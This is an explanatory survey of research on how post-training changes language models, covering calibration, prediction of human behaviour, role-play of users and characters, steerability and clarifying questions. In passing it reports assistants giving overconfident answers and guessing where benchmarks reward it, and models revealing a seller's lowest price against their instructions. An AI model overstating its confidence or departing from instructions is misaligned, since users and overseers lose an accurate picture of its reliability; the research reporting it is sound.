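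To see what made the assistants' own text so predictable, the team collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, adjusting the sampling so that the base models and assistants used a similar variety of short phrases. Still, on average, the most common ten-token phrase for a prompt appeared in 60% of an assistant's answers. When asked how Python differs from JavaScript, a Llama 2 assistant repeated several long passages word for word and in the same order across many answers, with more varied text in between. The team calls these passages "anchor spans" and compares them to an outline.

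Li and colleagues argue that a model can plan a long answer more easily if it returns to passages whose continuation it can predict, because it can't plan ahead if its text might change direction after any word. To predict other people's text, however, a model has to keep many continuations open. Li and colleagues therefore expect some trade-off between acting and predicting in any model of fixed capacity, even with better training methods.

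They also found that an assistant's internal activity contained more information about its own upcoming tokens than a base model's did. This fits the idea that assistants plan ahead, but repetitive text is easier to predict whether or not the model plans. The trade-off may matter little in practice if a large model can switch between acting and predicting, or if a system uses an assistant to act and a base model to predict.

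### Psych-201

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* extends the question from what people write to what they do. It introduces Psych-201, a dataset of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Each transcript contains the instructions, stimuli and responses from one person's session, and the model has to predict each response from everything before it.

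In one experiment, participants press E if a compound is a real English word and R if it isn't. The participant in the published example correctly rejected "bunkpunk" but wrongly rejected "seaplane". To predict people's answers well, a model has to allow for this mistake, which a good assistant doing the task should avoid.

The study compared how well base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families and their post-trained versions predicted participants' responses, measured by negative log-likelihood. It reports the differences as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. Post-trained models did worse by 0.11 after instruction tuning, 0.14 after reasoning training and 0.07 after training to process images.

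These effects are below even a d of 0.2, which conventionally counts as small. If the scores were normally distributed, a d of 0.11 would mean that a random score from the instruction-tuned model was worse than one from the base model about 53% of the time. For reasoning models, the figure would be 54%.

Base models won almost every comparison, but the loss from fine-tuning can look small because some human responses are much harder to predict than others. This loss would rarely matter for a single forecast. It matters more to a researcher who simulates thousands of participants, because adding participants averages out random error but not a consistent bias.

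The gap has grown in the Qwen family, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same period, so the newer assistants may be no worse at it than the older ones, even though they fall further short of their base models.

### More than lost randomness

The reduced variety described in the previous section is a likely reason for the post-trained models' worse NLL, since people's choices vary and a model that nearly always expects the same choice will score badly. But reduced variety alone would not change a model's top choice, as in the example with A, B and C, so it would not lower accuracy. The post-trained models were also less accurate on experiments with a fixed set of options, so post-training must have changed some of their top choices.

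The largest losses were in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. The paper suggests that base models learn people's shortcuts and biases from text, and that reasoning training replaces them with correct answers. The main results come from tests without the chat format, so the format did not cause these losses. Adding it made the predictions worse.

Telling a model about the person didn't improve its predictions either. The researchers put an interview before each transcript, giving details such as the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. The effect on predictions was between d = −0.02 and d = 0.02 for both base models and assistants. It was negligible even in developmental experiments, where age is known to affect behaviour, possibly because the transcript already contained the person's earlier choices, which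 probably predict the next one better than nationality does. Personal details might be more useful for predicting someone's first response, or the average response of a group.

The choice of model can matter more than the prompt. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open-weight models how likely travellers with various profiles were to choose each of 300 US airports. Different sizes of Llama agreed on the five most likely destinations less than 13% of the time, and changing the model shifted the answers more than changing the prompt did. The study had no human choices to compare the answers with, but models that disagree this much can't all be close to the truth.

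Fine-tuning can also make a model better at predicting people. Centaur is a model fine-tuned on human choices from Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. On tasks outside its training data, it predicted people better by d = 0.28 (standard error 0.10). That is about twice the loss from reasoning training, though the margin of error is wide. The loss in assistants therefore comes from what post-training aims at, not from fine-tuning itself. Centaur doesn't show that one model can be both a good assistant and a good predictor of people, since it was trained only to predict.

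### When assistants predict better

Assistant models sometimes predict people's behavior better than base models do. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their assistant versions on 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, for example, two players took turns proposing how to split a sum that shrank with each round. For each pair, they checked which model's probabilities correlated better with the human choices. They also tested games played only once and choices between lotteries. They excluded pairs whose predictions were unreliable or uninformative.

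| Human decisions | Pairs where the base model won | Pairs where the assistant won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games, such as the prisoner's dilemma | 81 | 13 |
| Matrix games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models kept their advantage when the prompt instead asked for a prediction of what a human would do in bargaining and negotiation, winning 105 comparisons and losing 3. If assistants had lost only because they were choosing their own best move, this change should have helped them more.

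Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models normative, meaning that they predict people will act as theory or good manners recommend. In games played once, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Assistants' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with that equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for base models. Over many rounds, people start to retaliate, return favours and build reputations, and the equilibrium predicts their choices less accurately. The assistants' success in some settings is also evidence against a general loss of knowledge about people.

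A simpler explanation for part of this is that base models are trained to continue texts, and a long record of one player's moves is a text. They may do better in later rounds because they make better use of that record, whatever norms the assistants have learned. The first-round results fit both explanations. With no history to use, assistants won more comparisons than base models in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion, but base models won more from the second round on. The team leaves open whether the effect comes from the use of history, models of the opponent or something else.

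Access to participants' earlier choices may also explain why base models did better across all domains of Psych-201, including choices between risky options, while assistants did better on Shapira and colleagues' lotteries. The Psych-201 transcripts include those choices, but the lottery test presented each problem separately and compared the model's probability for each option with the share of people who chose it.

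### Calibration

A model can also be asked to predict whether its own answer is right. It is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that answers given with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. Confidence can mean the probability the model assigns to an answer, how often it gives the same answer across samples, or a figure it states in its reply.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) found that the base version of GPT-4 was highly calibrated on a set of multiple-choice questions. Post-training made its calibration significantly worse, so its probabilities became a worse guide to which answers to trust, even though the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams.

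*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why base models should be calibrated although nobody trains them for it. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 70% in cases where that answer is right only 60% of the time. If there are just two possible answers, lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the model's average negative log-likelihood (NLL) from 0.696 to 0.673. Pretraining minimizes NLL, so it should find easy improvements of this kind. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment of its confidence would lower its loss.

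A model rewarded for correct answers does best by always giving the answer most likely to be right. If that answer is right 60% of the time, the model's samples imply 100% confidence in an answer that is wrong 40% of the time.

The argument requires the model to be able to predict its likely answers before it starts writing. It therefore implies that step-by-step reasoning can also harm calibration, because the model may be unable to predict the answer its reasoning will reach. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 evaluations, drawing 50 answers to each question and grouping those with the same meaning. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Assistants were often overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the version with only SFT stayed better calibrated than the one that also had DPO. But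 base models became underconfident when they reasoned through mathematics problems. Their most common answer was almost always right, although many of their samples disagreed with it.

### How large the calibration gap is

A common measure of calibration is expected calibration error. It groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its number of predictions. If half of a model's answers have 90% confidence and 70% of them are right, and the other half have 60% confidence and 60% of them are right, the error is 10%.

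In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured it for six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They ran each assistant with and without the chat format to separate the format's effect from the training's.

| Model | Base | Assistant, plain prompt | Assistant, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6% | 11.8% | 16.7% |
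| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7% | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3% | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0% | 11.3% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2% | 38.4% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3% | 22.3% | 24.5% |

Post-training added 13.1 percentage points to the calibration error on average, and the chat format added another 2.7. In each family, the larger assistant was better calibrated than the smaller one. All six assistants were more accurate than their base models, but their confidence gives users less warning of wrong answers.

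The chat format also affects how confident assistants are in an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed assistants the same answer either as their own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, at 8 to 22 points. Confidence in the four options for a question should add up to 100%, but when the answers were presented as the model's own, the total averaged about 198% to 315%.

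This suggests that users can improve calibration by pasting the model's answer into a new user message before asking how confident it is. In the open models, this brought calibration close to that of the base models in many cases. It works without retraining, so at least some of the miscalibration depends on how the user asks.

### Which training does the damage

Reinforcement learning can make a model's confidence misleading before it reasons but leave it informative afterward. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained one assistant, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in several ways on the same mathematics problems. Before reasoning, the reinforcement-learning version did worse than chance at predicting its own success. Given one problem it would solve and one it wouldn't, it was more confident about the solvable one only 32% of the time, compared with 59% for the original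 assistant. After reasoning, taking a vote among only the most confident tenth of its solutions raised its accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. The same filter lowered the accuracy of the version trained with supervised fine-tuning from 59.8% to 54.4%.

Evaluation also encourages guessing. Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", the same as for a wrong answer (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026). A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty, and developers who train for such scores will get models that guess.

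More training can repair some of the damage. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that SFT restored well-calibrated confidence in Qwen3-4B, whose original training had ended with reinforcement learning. Training on the standard solutions to GSM8K's school mathematics problems cut accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, but training on the model's own correct solutions instead raised it to 94.6%.

Another method leaves the assistant unchanged and uses a base model to correct its confidence. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports that this cut GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%. The base model was Gemma 3 12B, a small model from a different company, so users can get better-calibrated confidence from an assistant even if its own base model was never released. For the same reason, the result doesn't show that GPT-4o itself had kept the information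 needed to correct its confidence.

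## Playing roles other than the assistant

A base model can continue the words of anyone who might appear in a text. Post-training trains it to speak as one character, the assistant, and makes that character the default. But people also ask models to play other characters, such as a confused customer, a political opponent or a villain.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the character that three open models play by default. They told each model to play 275 characters and recorded its average internal activity (the numbers the network computes as it writes) for each one. The activity varied mainly along one scale, with characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. When the models played no character, their activity was almost at the consultants' end. A model told to be a lawyer would typically say it was a language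 model that could help with legal questions, but pushing its activity away from the consultants' end made it more likely to claim to be a lawyer.

The same pattern appeared when the team ran the characters' text through the base version of one model, Gemma 2. Post-training therefore seems to select one speaker from those the model had already learned in pretraining. According to Lu and colleagues, post-training "only loosely tethers" the model to that speaker, and emotional conversations or questions about the model's own nature could make it drift. A model can slip out of the assistant's role when nobody wants it to and still play other roles badly when asked.

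### Writing the user's messages

Supervised fine-tuning normally gives a model no practice at playing the user. This matters because developers test and train assistants in simulated conversations, where another assistant usually plays the user.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a model, UserLM-8b, to play the user instead of the assistant. They took about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection and had GPT-4o summarize what each user wanted. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Base to write the user's next message, given the summary and the conversation so far, and to output an end-of-conversation marker after the assistant's last reply.

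The team compared it with assistants prompted to act as users, spread information over several short messages and make occasional typos. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| Measure | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Words copied from the summary of the goal | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Detector's confidence that a person wrote the message | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
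| Ending the conversation when the real user did (F1, out of 100) | 1.4 | 63.5 | not measured |
| Staying in the user's role | 38.9% | 94.0% | not measured |
| Keeping to the goal when offered a distraction | 71.0% | 94.7% | not measured |

In one test of whether a model stays in the role of a user, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, broke role by trying to answer the question about 61% of the time. GPT-4o-mini did so only about 20% of the time, so a more capable assistant isn't necessarily better at simulating a user.

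Language models seem to write poorly as users mostly because they haven't been trained to, not because post-training removed the ability. With no extra training, Llama 3 8B Base predicted real users' messages slightly worse than its assistant version did, with a perplexity of 40.9 compared with 36.3 on a second collection of chats. UserLM-8b, which was trained to write as a user, reached 7.4. Assistant training still did some harm, since user models trained from a base model were better than those trained from an assistant.

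Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o solve math and programming problems in conversation with each simulator. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. UserLM-8b repeated itself, varied its pace and added demands such as avoiding Python's built-in min and max functions.

Real users might not cause the same drop. UserLM-8b conveyed only about 76% of the details of each task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, so the assistant sometimes had less information. Nobody gave the same tasks to people for comparison.

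### Comparing simulated users with people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the behaviour of 31 user simulators with that of 451 people. They recruited the people to play the customers in the 165 tasks of τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents for an airline and a shop.

The simulated customers were too cooperative. They tended to give all their information at the start and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change plans quietly, whereas people pushed back. Agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people, so a developer relying on the simulations would overestimate how well an agent would serve real customers.

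When one group of human participants was compared with another, it scored 92.7 out of 100 on an overall index of similarity to people. The best simulator, a prompted DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while UserLM-8b scored 62.0, below most of the prompted assistants. UserLM-8b reacted to the agent's errors more like a person than GPT-4o did, but the way it shared information was much less human-like.

One possible reason is that UserLM-8b learned to work from a brief summary of a goal, while τ-bench gives the customer a detailed set of goals and constraints. The human participants also followed these instructions rather than pursuing problems of their own. Training on real users' messages therefore helps in conversations like those in the training data but doesn't produce a realistic customer for every setting.

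### Training assistants with simulated users

An unrealistic simulated user does more harm if an assistant learns from it. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct prompted to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat.

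They then paired each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. The table shows average scores out of 100 from AI judges. The last row uses a simulator built from a separate set of real conversations, which no assistant had encountered in training.

| Simulated user in the test | Before training | Trained with the role-playing model | Trained with the human-data simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
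| Role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Human-data simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second human-data simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the role-playing model gained 20 points with that model but only 12 with the human-data simulators. The assistant trained with the human-data simulator gained at least 20 points with all three.

The first assistant's gains disappeared when real people judged it. In a study of writing tasks, 283 participants preferred it to the original assistant 50.6% of the time, no better than chance, and preferred the assistant trained with the human-data simulator 58.1% of the time. The study covered only writing and one small assistant, but it is stronger evidence than the scores from AI judges, which could reward habits that people don't value.

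On WildBench, a test built from held-out WildChat conversations, the assistant trained with a plain role-playing user beat the original assistant 55.4% of the time. Better prompts, with real opening messages and varied personas such as an impatient user, raised this to 61.3%, compared with 68.4% for the human-data simulator. A larger role-playing model brought no significant further gain, but a larger human-data simulator raised the win rate to 75.0%. WildBench may favour the human-data simulators somewhat, since their training data also came from WildChat.

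The simulator trained on human data started as an assistant, so assistant training doesn't prevent a model from later learning to play the user. To learn this, the model needs examples of what users write, and a prompt can only describe that writing.

### The pull back to the assistant

Language models prompted to simulate users drift back towards the assistant's manner. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in a model's internal activity. They had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on each of 720 conversations twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. They then subtracted the assistant's activity from the user's, which cancelled out much of what the two reflections shared, such as the topic. They averaged the differences to get a direction they called the user role vector.

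They then steered the model by adding this vector to its activity as it wrote. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how closely they resembled a real user's, the model's requests scored 1.51 without steering and 3.76 with a push of strength 0.3 (30% of the activity's size). A push in the opposite direction lowered the score to 1.05. For a request about assembling furniture, the push towards the user produced a short plea for help, while the push towards the assistant produced a long list of steps. Most assistant-like traits, such as being cooperative or accommodating, pointed weakly away from the user direction.

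Steering was less successful at reproducing people's behaviour. When asked to predict when real users would abandon a conversation, the steered model predicted more departures but was hardly more accurate about their timing. The team also had the model play a student in mathematics tutoring and compared its messages with those of real students.

| Share of messages showing | Real students | No steering | Steering at 0.3 |
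|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| A mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| A clarifying question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

Steering brought the rate of misunderstanding close to that of real students but produced far too much doubt and too many mistakes. It also made the model follow descriptions of individual students less closely, because a single vector pushes every simulated student towards the same average user. A detailed profile in the prompt improved overall similarity to the real students much more than steering did.

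The vector therefore supports the claim that the model represents the two roles differently more strongly than the claim that a single direction accounts for bad simulation. The main analysis also used a model that had already been post-trained, so it doesn't show whether post-training created the direction or whether it mostly came from pretraining, as Lu and colleagues' axis did.

### Taking the opposing view

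To play a role, a model may need to change its opinions as well as its manner. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether training a model towards one view makes it worse at presenting the opposite view on request. This ability is part of steerability, which is how faithfully a model adopts a perspective when told to.

They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two reasonable actions that reflect opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions. For example, a traveller can fix an itinerary in advance or leave it open, depending on how comfortable they are with uncertainty. Other dimensions contrast individual goals with group goals, or deference to authority with an equal voice for everyone.

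For each dimension, the team trained one copy of a model towards each end, making 12 copies per model and method. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They tested the copies on questions left out of training, including all those about work and family, and measured three things:

- The default is how often the model picks the trained view when the prompt doesn't ask for either.
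- Steerability is how often it picks the right action for both views when told to follow each in turn.
- Recognition is how often it can identify which action expresses each view, again for both views.

The results for Llama 3.1 after SFT were extreme. The last row shows what happened after a further round of training on recognition questions.

| Stage | Trained view by default | Steerability | Recognition |
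|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After one-sided SFT | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After recognition training | 90% | 95% | 94% |

Steerability had already fallen to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 training steps. It fell just as much on questions about work and family, so the models had learned to favour a value across topics, not only in the situations they were trained on.

The models kept more of this ability when they answered in their own words. An AI judge rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully expresses the requested view. When the team asked for the view that training opposed, Llama 3.1's average fell from 6.28 to 5.12. The model could still argue somewhat for a view it almost never selected in the multiple-choice test.

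### How much training pressure it takes

Preference training produced the same two effects, but not always together. Dierking and colleagues use β for the inverse of the β in the earlier sections, so their values are converted here, and a larger β means a stronger KL penalty. DPO with a β of 2 made the trained view the default almost everywhere but left steerability above 80%, so a strong default doesn't have to make a model inflexible. With a β of 0.05, steerability fell below 25%.

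With RLHF, models defaulted to the trained view on 52% of questions at a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.2, 69% at 0.05 and 90% at 0.02. Steerability fell during training at every β, and fell faster when the penalty was weaker. But in free-form answers, the loss of steerability depended on the length of training, and the runs with the weakest penalties ended up more steerable than some with stronger ones. So a stronger KL penalty does not reliably protect steerability.

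Disagreement among raters did little to keep the majority view from becoming the default unless the raters were almost evenly split. When the team reversed the preferred answer on a quarter of the training questions, the majority view still became the default on 93% of test questions at the weakest penalty, about the same as with unanimous labels. With 45% reversed, the figure fell to 70%.

These experiments are deliberately artificial. Real developers combine many objectives and don't usually train a model to take the same side on every question about a value. The team also ran each configuration only once. The results show that one-sided training can destroy steerability under these conditions, but they don't measure how much steerability a commercial assistant has lost.

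### Failing to recognize a view or refusing to take it

A model that won't argue for a view may be refusing, or it may be unable to tell what the view implies. To distinguish these, the recognition test shows the model the same two actions and asks which one fits the view, without asking it to adopt that view. If the model recognizes the right action but won't choose it when told to, it is probably refusing. On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed the recognition test, so refusal explained only a small share of the loss.

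Results from recognition training supported this explanation. The team took the Llama 3.1 copies that had lost their steerability and trained them only on recognition questions about both views. A few updates restored most of this ability, though most copies still defaulted to the trained view. This probably worked because, to answer these questions, the model had to read the description of a view and choose accordingly, which is also most of what steering requires. During one-sided training, it could ignore everything except which action matched the trained view.

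This quick recovery suggests that the ability was hidden rather than lost, since a few updates on multiple-choice questions are unlikely to have taught the model six cultural dimensions from scratch. The free-form answers also suggest this.

The recognition test may also overstate how much the models failed to understand. A model has to be right about both views to pass, so random guessing would pass about 25% of the time, but the trained models scored only 11%. A model that always picked its trained answer would score zero on both recognition and steerability, so some of the failures may come from a habit of choosing one answer rather than from confusion about what the views mean. As Dierking and colleagues note, the two kinds of prompt are also worded similarly, so recognition training may have helped partly as practice for the steering test.

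In a second experiment, the team trained models towards the majority opinions of one of two groups in Pew Research Center surveys, such as very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. On political questions, steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training then raised both to around 65%. Better recognition can evidently help a model follow a requested view, but steerability can also fall while recognition rises.

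Recognition training leaves the one-sided default in place. To change the default, the team proposes a second penalty, which grows as the model's mix of views moves away from a mix the developer has chosen. If p(s) is the share of replies expressing view s after ordinary RLHF, and q(s) is the target share, the best share under the new objective is:

new share of s ∝ p(s)^(1 − a) · q(s)^a, where a = w / (w + β)

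Here w is the weight of the new penalty and β is the weight of the KL penalty, as in the earlier sections. Suppose ordinary RLHF would produce one view 99% of the time and the target is an even split. With w equal to β, that view's share falls to about 91%, and with w nine times as large as β, it falls to about 61%. The new penalty does not change the relative probabilities of replies that express the same view. In two preliminary tests, the method moved the mix of views on one dimension closer to its target while the model learned to favour one side of another dimension. The team has not yet shown that the method also preserves steerability.

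### Villains who shout instead of scheming

A model can agree to play a fictional villain and still play it badly. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked leading models of the time to play 800 characters from existing stories, divided equally among four moral levels. They told each model that it was an expert actor, to make it less likely to refuse. An AI judge then deducted points wherever the performance didn't fit the character.

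Average scores were 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists, where characters become selfish rather than malicious. In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to talk her way into a suspicious king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 turned it into a shouting match with insults and physical threats. The model didn't refuse to write hostility, but it missed the calculated deceit that defined both characters.

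Yi and colleagues blame models' weak portrayals of villains on safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. This is plausible, but their evidence doesn't isolate safety training as the cause. They compared finished assistants with one another, not with their base models, and manipulative characters may simply be harder to write. Among the moral paragons, even loyalty, a positive trait, lost as many points as negative traits did on average. The two lowest villain scores belonged to Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3, not to the Claude models that the paper singles out as strongly aligned.

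A recognition test would help here too, because failing to write the lines a deceitful character would say is a different problem from being unable to identify them.

### Difficult patients and stubborn negotiators

Medical training needs simulated patients who are reluctant, frightened or hard to understand. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) names oversharing and too little variety in behaviour as the most common problems with simulated patients. Zhou and colleagues found similar faults in simulated customers.

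Prompts can still make a simulated patient more difficult. In *DischargeBench* (2026), eight models explained discharge instructions to simulated patients with different personalities. Every model did worst with distrustful patients and second worst with anxious ones. GPT-5.5's score on one measure fell from 0.80 with neutral patients to 0.53 with distrustful ones, who often couldn't restate their diagnosis afterwards. Doctors report similar difficulties, but a more difficult patient isn't necessarily realistic, as the exaggerated students in Jeong and colleagues' study show.

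Developers can also build checks into the software around the model. The patient simulator in *ResidencyRL* (2026) drafts each reply and then checks it against eleven kinds of failure, including being too cooperative. The underlying model is an ordinary assistant, Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the checks are meant to correct how it plays the patient without retraining it.

Assistants can be soft negotiators in some ways and rigid in others. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) had people and several small OpenAI models negotiate a sale in which the seller could accept as little as $225,000. People usually settled at $230,000, the middle of the range acceptable to both sides. Several models playing the seller revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions, which looks more like failing to stay in the role than refusing to play it. But GPT-4o-mini made concessions more rigidly than people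 did when it played the seller. Two of the models also tended towards $225,000 whichever side they played. That is the best possible price for the buyer and the worst for the seller, so generosity alone doesn't explain the models' trouble.

A cooperative style can still lead to a good deal. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) studied a different bargaining game and found that language models tended to make concessions and propose deals the other side would accept, yet agents based on GPT-4o could gain as much as people did. A test that measured only the final gains would have missed how differently the models and people negotiated.

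## Asking questions and handling requests that arrive in parts

The simulated customers in the previous section tended to give all their information at the start. Real users often leave out something the assistant needs. The assistant then has to ask, wait or guess, and it usually guesses. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of chat logs in which people were 15 times as likely as language models to ask follow-up questions.

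### What a wrong guess costs

Suppose a user asks who won the football final, and is equally likely to mean American football or soccer. The assistant can pick a sport and answer, or ask which one the user means. A rater who didn't write the request may find either reading reasonable, and so give the answer 8 out of 10 and the clarifying question only 4, because it contains no answer. Preference training on ratings like these teaches the model to guess what the user means instead of asking.

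The order reverses if the rater waits one more turn and scores what the user ends up with. If a right answer is worth 8 points and having to reply to a question first subtracts 1, asking is worth 7, whichever sport the user meant. Guessing is worth 8 to half the users and nothing to the other half, or 4 on average.

Users can correct a wrong guess, so "nothing" may be too harsh. If the guess is right with probability p, a wrong guess costs k points and a question costs c, asking is better when:

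(1 − p) · k > c

When p is 50% and c is 1, asking is better than guessing if a wrong guess loses more than 2 points. When p is 90%, a wrong guess would have to lose more than 10 points, which is more than the right answer is worth, so a good assistant shouldn't ask about every small ambiguity. The decision depends heavily on k, and therefore on how well a conversation recovers after a wrong guess.

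### Judging a question by the next turn

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) attributed assistants' reluctance to ask questions to this kind of labelling, and tried labelling one turn later. They used factual questions from Google searches. Many of these questions had several accepted answers because people had interpreted them differently. For each accepted answer, they simulated a user who wanted that answer.

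A model wrote six candidate clarifying questions for each search. The simulated users replied to each candidate, and a second model then gave each user a final answer. A candidate's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted, and the team used DPO to train the model to prefer the high-scoring candidates. For comparison, they ranked the same candidates with an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences. The table shows F1 scores for the final answers on 1,960 test questions.

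| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Ask, after SFT only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Ask, with single-turn preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Ask, with next-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Looking one turn ahead improved results by 4 to 6 points over using single-turn preferences. This is good evidence that a single-turn reward model is bad at telling useful questions from useless ones. It is weaker evidence for the original diagnosis, because every candidate was a question. Zhang and colleagues collected no human ratings comparing guesses with questions, and they present the claim that raters prefer a presumptuous answer as speculation.

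Asking also raised Llama 2's F1 from 25.4 to 38.3 on questions with only one accepted answer, so some of the gain may have come from hints in the replies. The simulated users knew the answer they wanted, and although the team discarded replies that stated it outright, the remaining replies could still narrow the possible answers.

The models were worse at deciding when to ask. A version of Llama 2 that could either answer or ask a clarifying question chose to ask in about 56% of cases. Its choice matched the human label of whether the question was ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate.

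### One request over several messages

Users may also give the assistant everything it needs, but one piece at a time. To test how models handle this, Laban and colleagues split 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. One school mathematics problem begins "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. A conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out, so a model could make several attempts.

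The team ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models from eight developers, including ten conversations for each combination of model, instruction and format. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's average scores out of 100 on the six tasks.

| Task | Original request | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
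| Calls to software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| School mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Captions for tables | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summaries with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Every model did worse on every task when the pieces of a request came one at a time, with an average drop of 39%. When all the pieces were listed in one message, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording the request explains little of the loss.

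Laban and colleagues then separated the drop into changes in best-case ability and unreliability. Best-case ability, the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, fell by 16%. Unreliability, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, rose by 112%. A model's good and bad runs on the same instruction ended up about 50 points apart.

The small fall in best-case ability could hide frequent failures. Four of the tasks give 100 points for a correct answer and none otherwise, so a model that succeeds in only two of ten runs still gets a best-case score of 100 on them.

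Splitting a request in two was enough to cause the problem, at least for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Unreliability stayed at around 30 points even with the temperature set to zero for both the user and the assistant. But neither model did much worse at translation when a German document arrived two sentences at a time, probably because new sentences don't change the translation of the earlier ones.

### Answers that come too early

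A model that answers the first message about Jay has to invent the numbers. When the user gives the real ones, the model tends to revise its first answer instead of starting again, and it keeps some of the invented details. On the Python and mathematics tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. On the other four tasks, models nearly always answered immediately.

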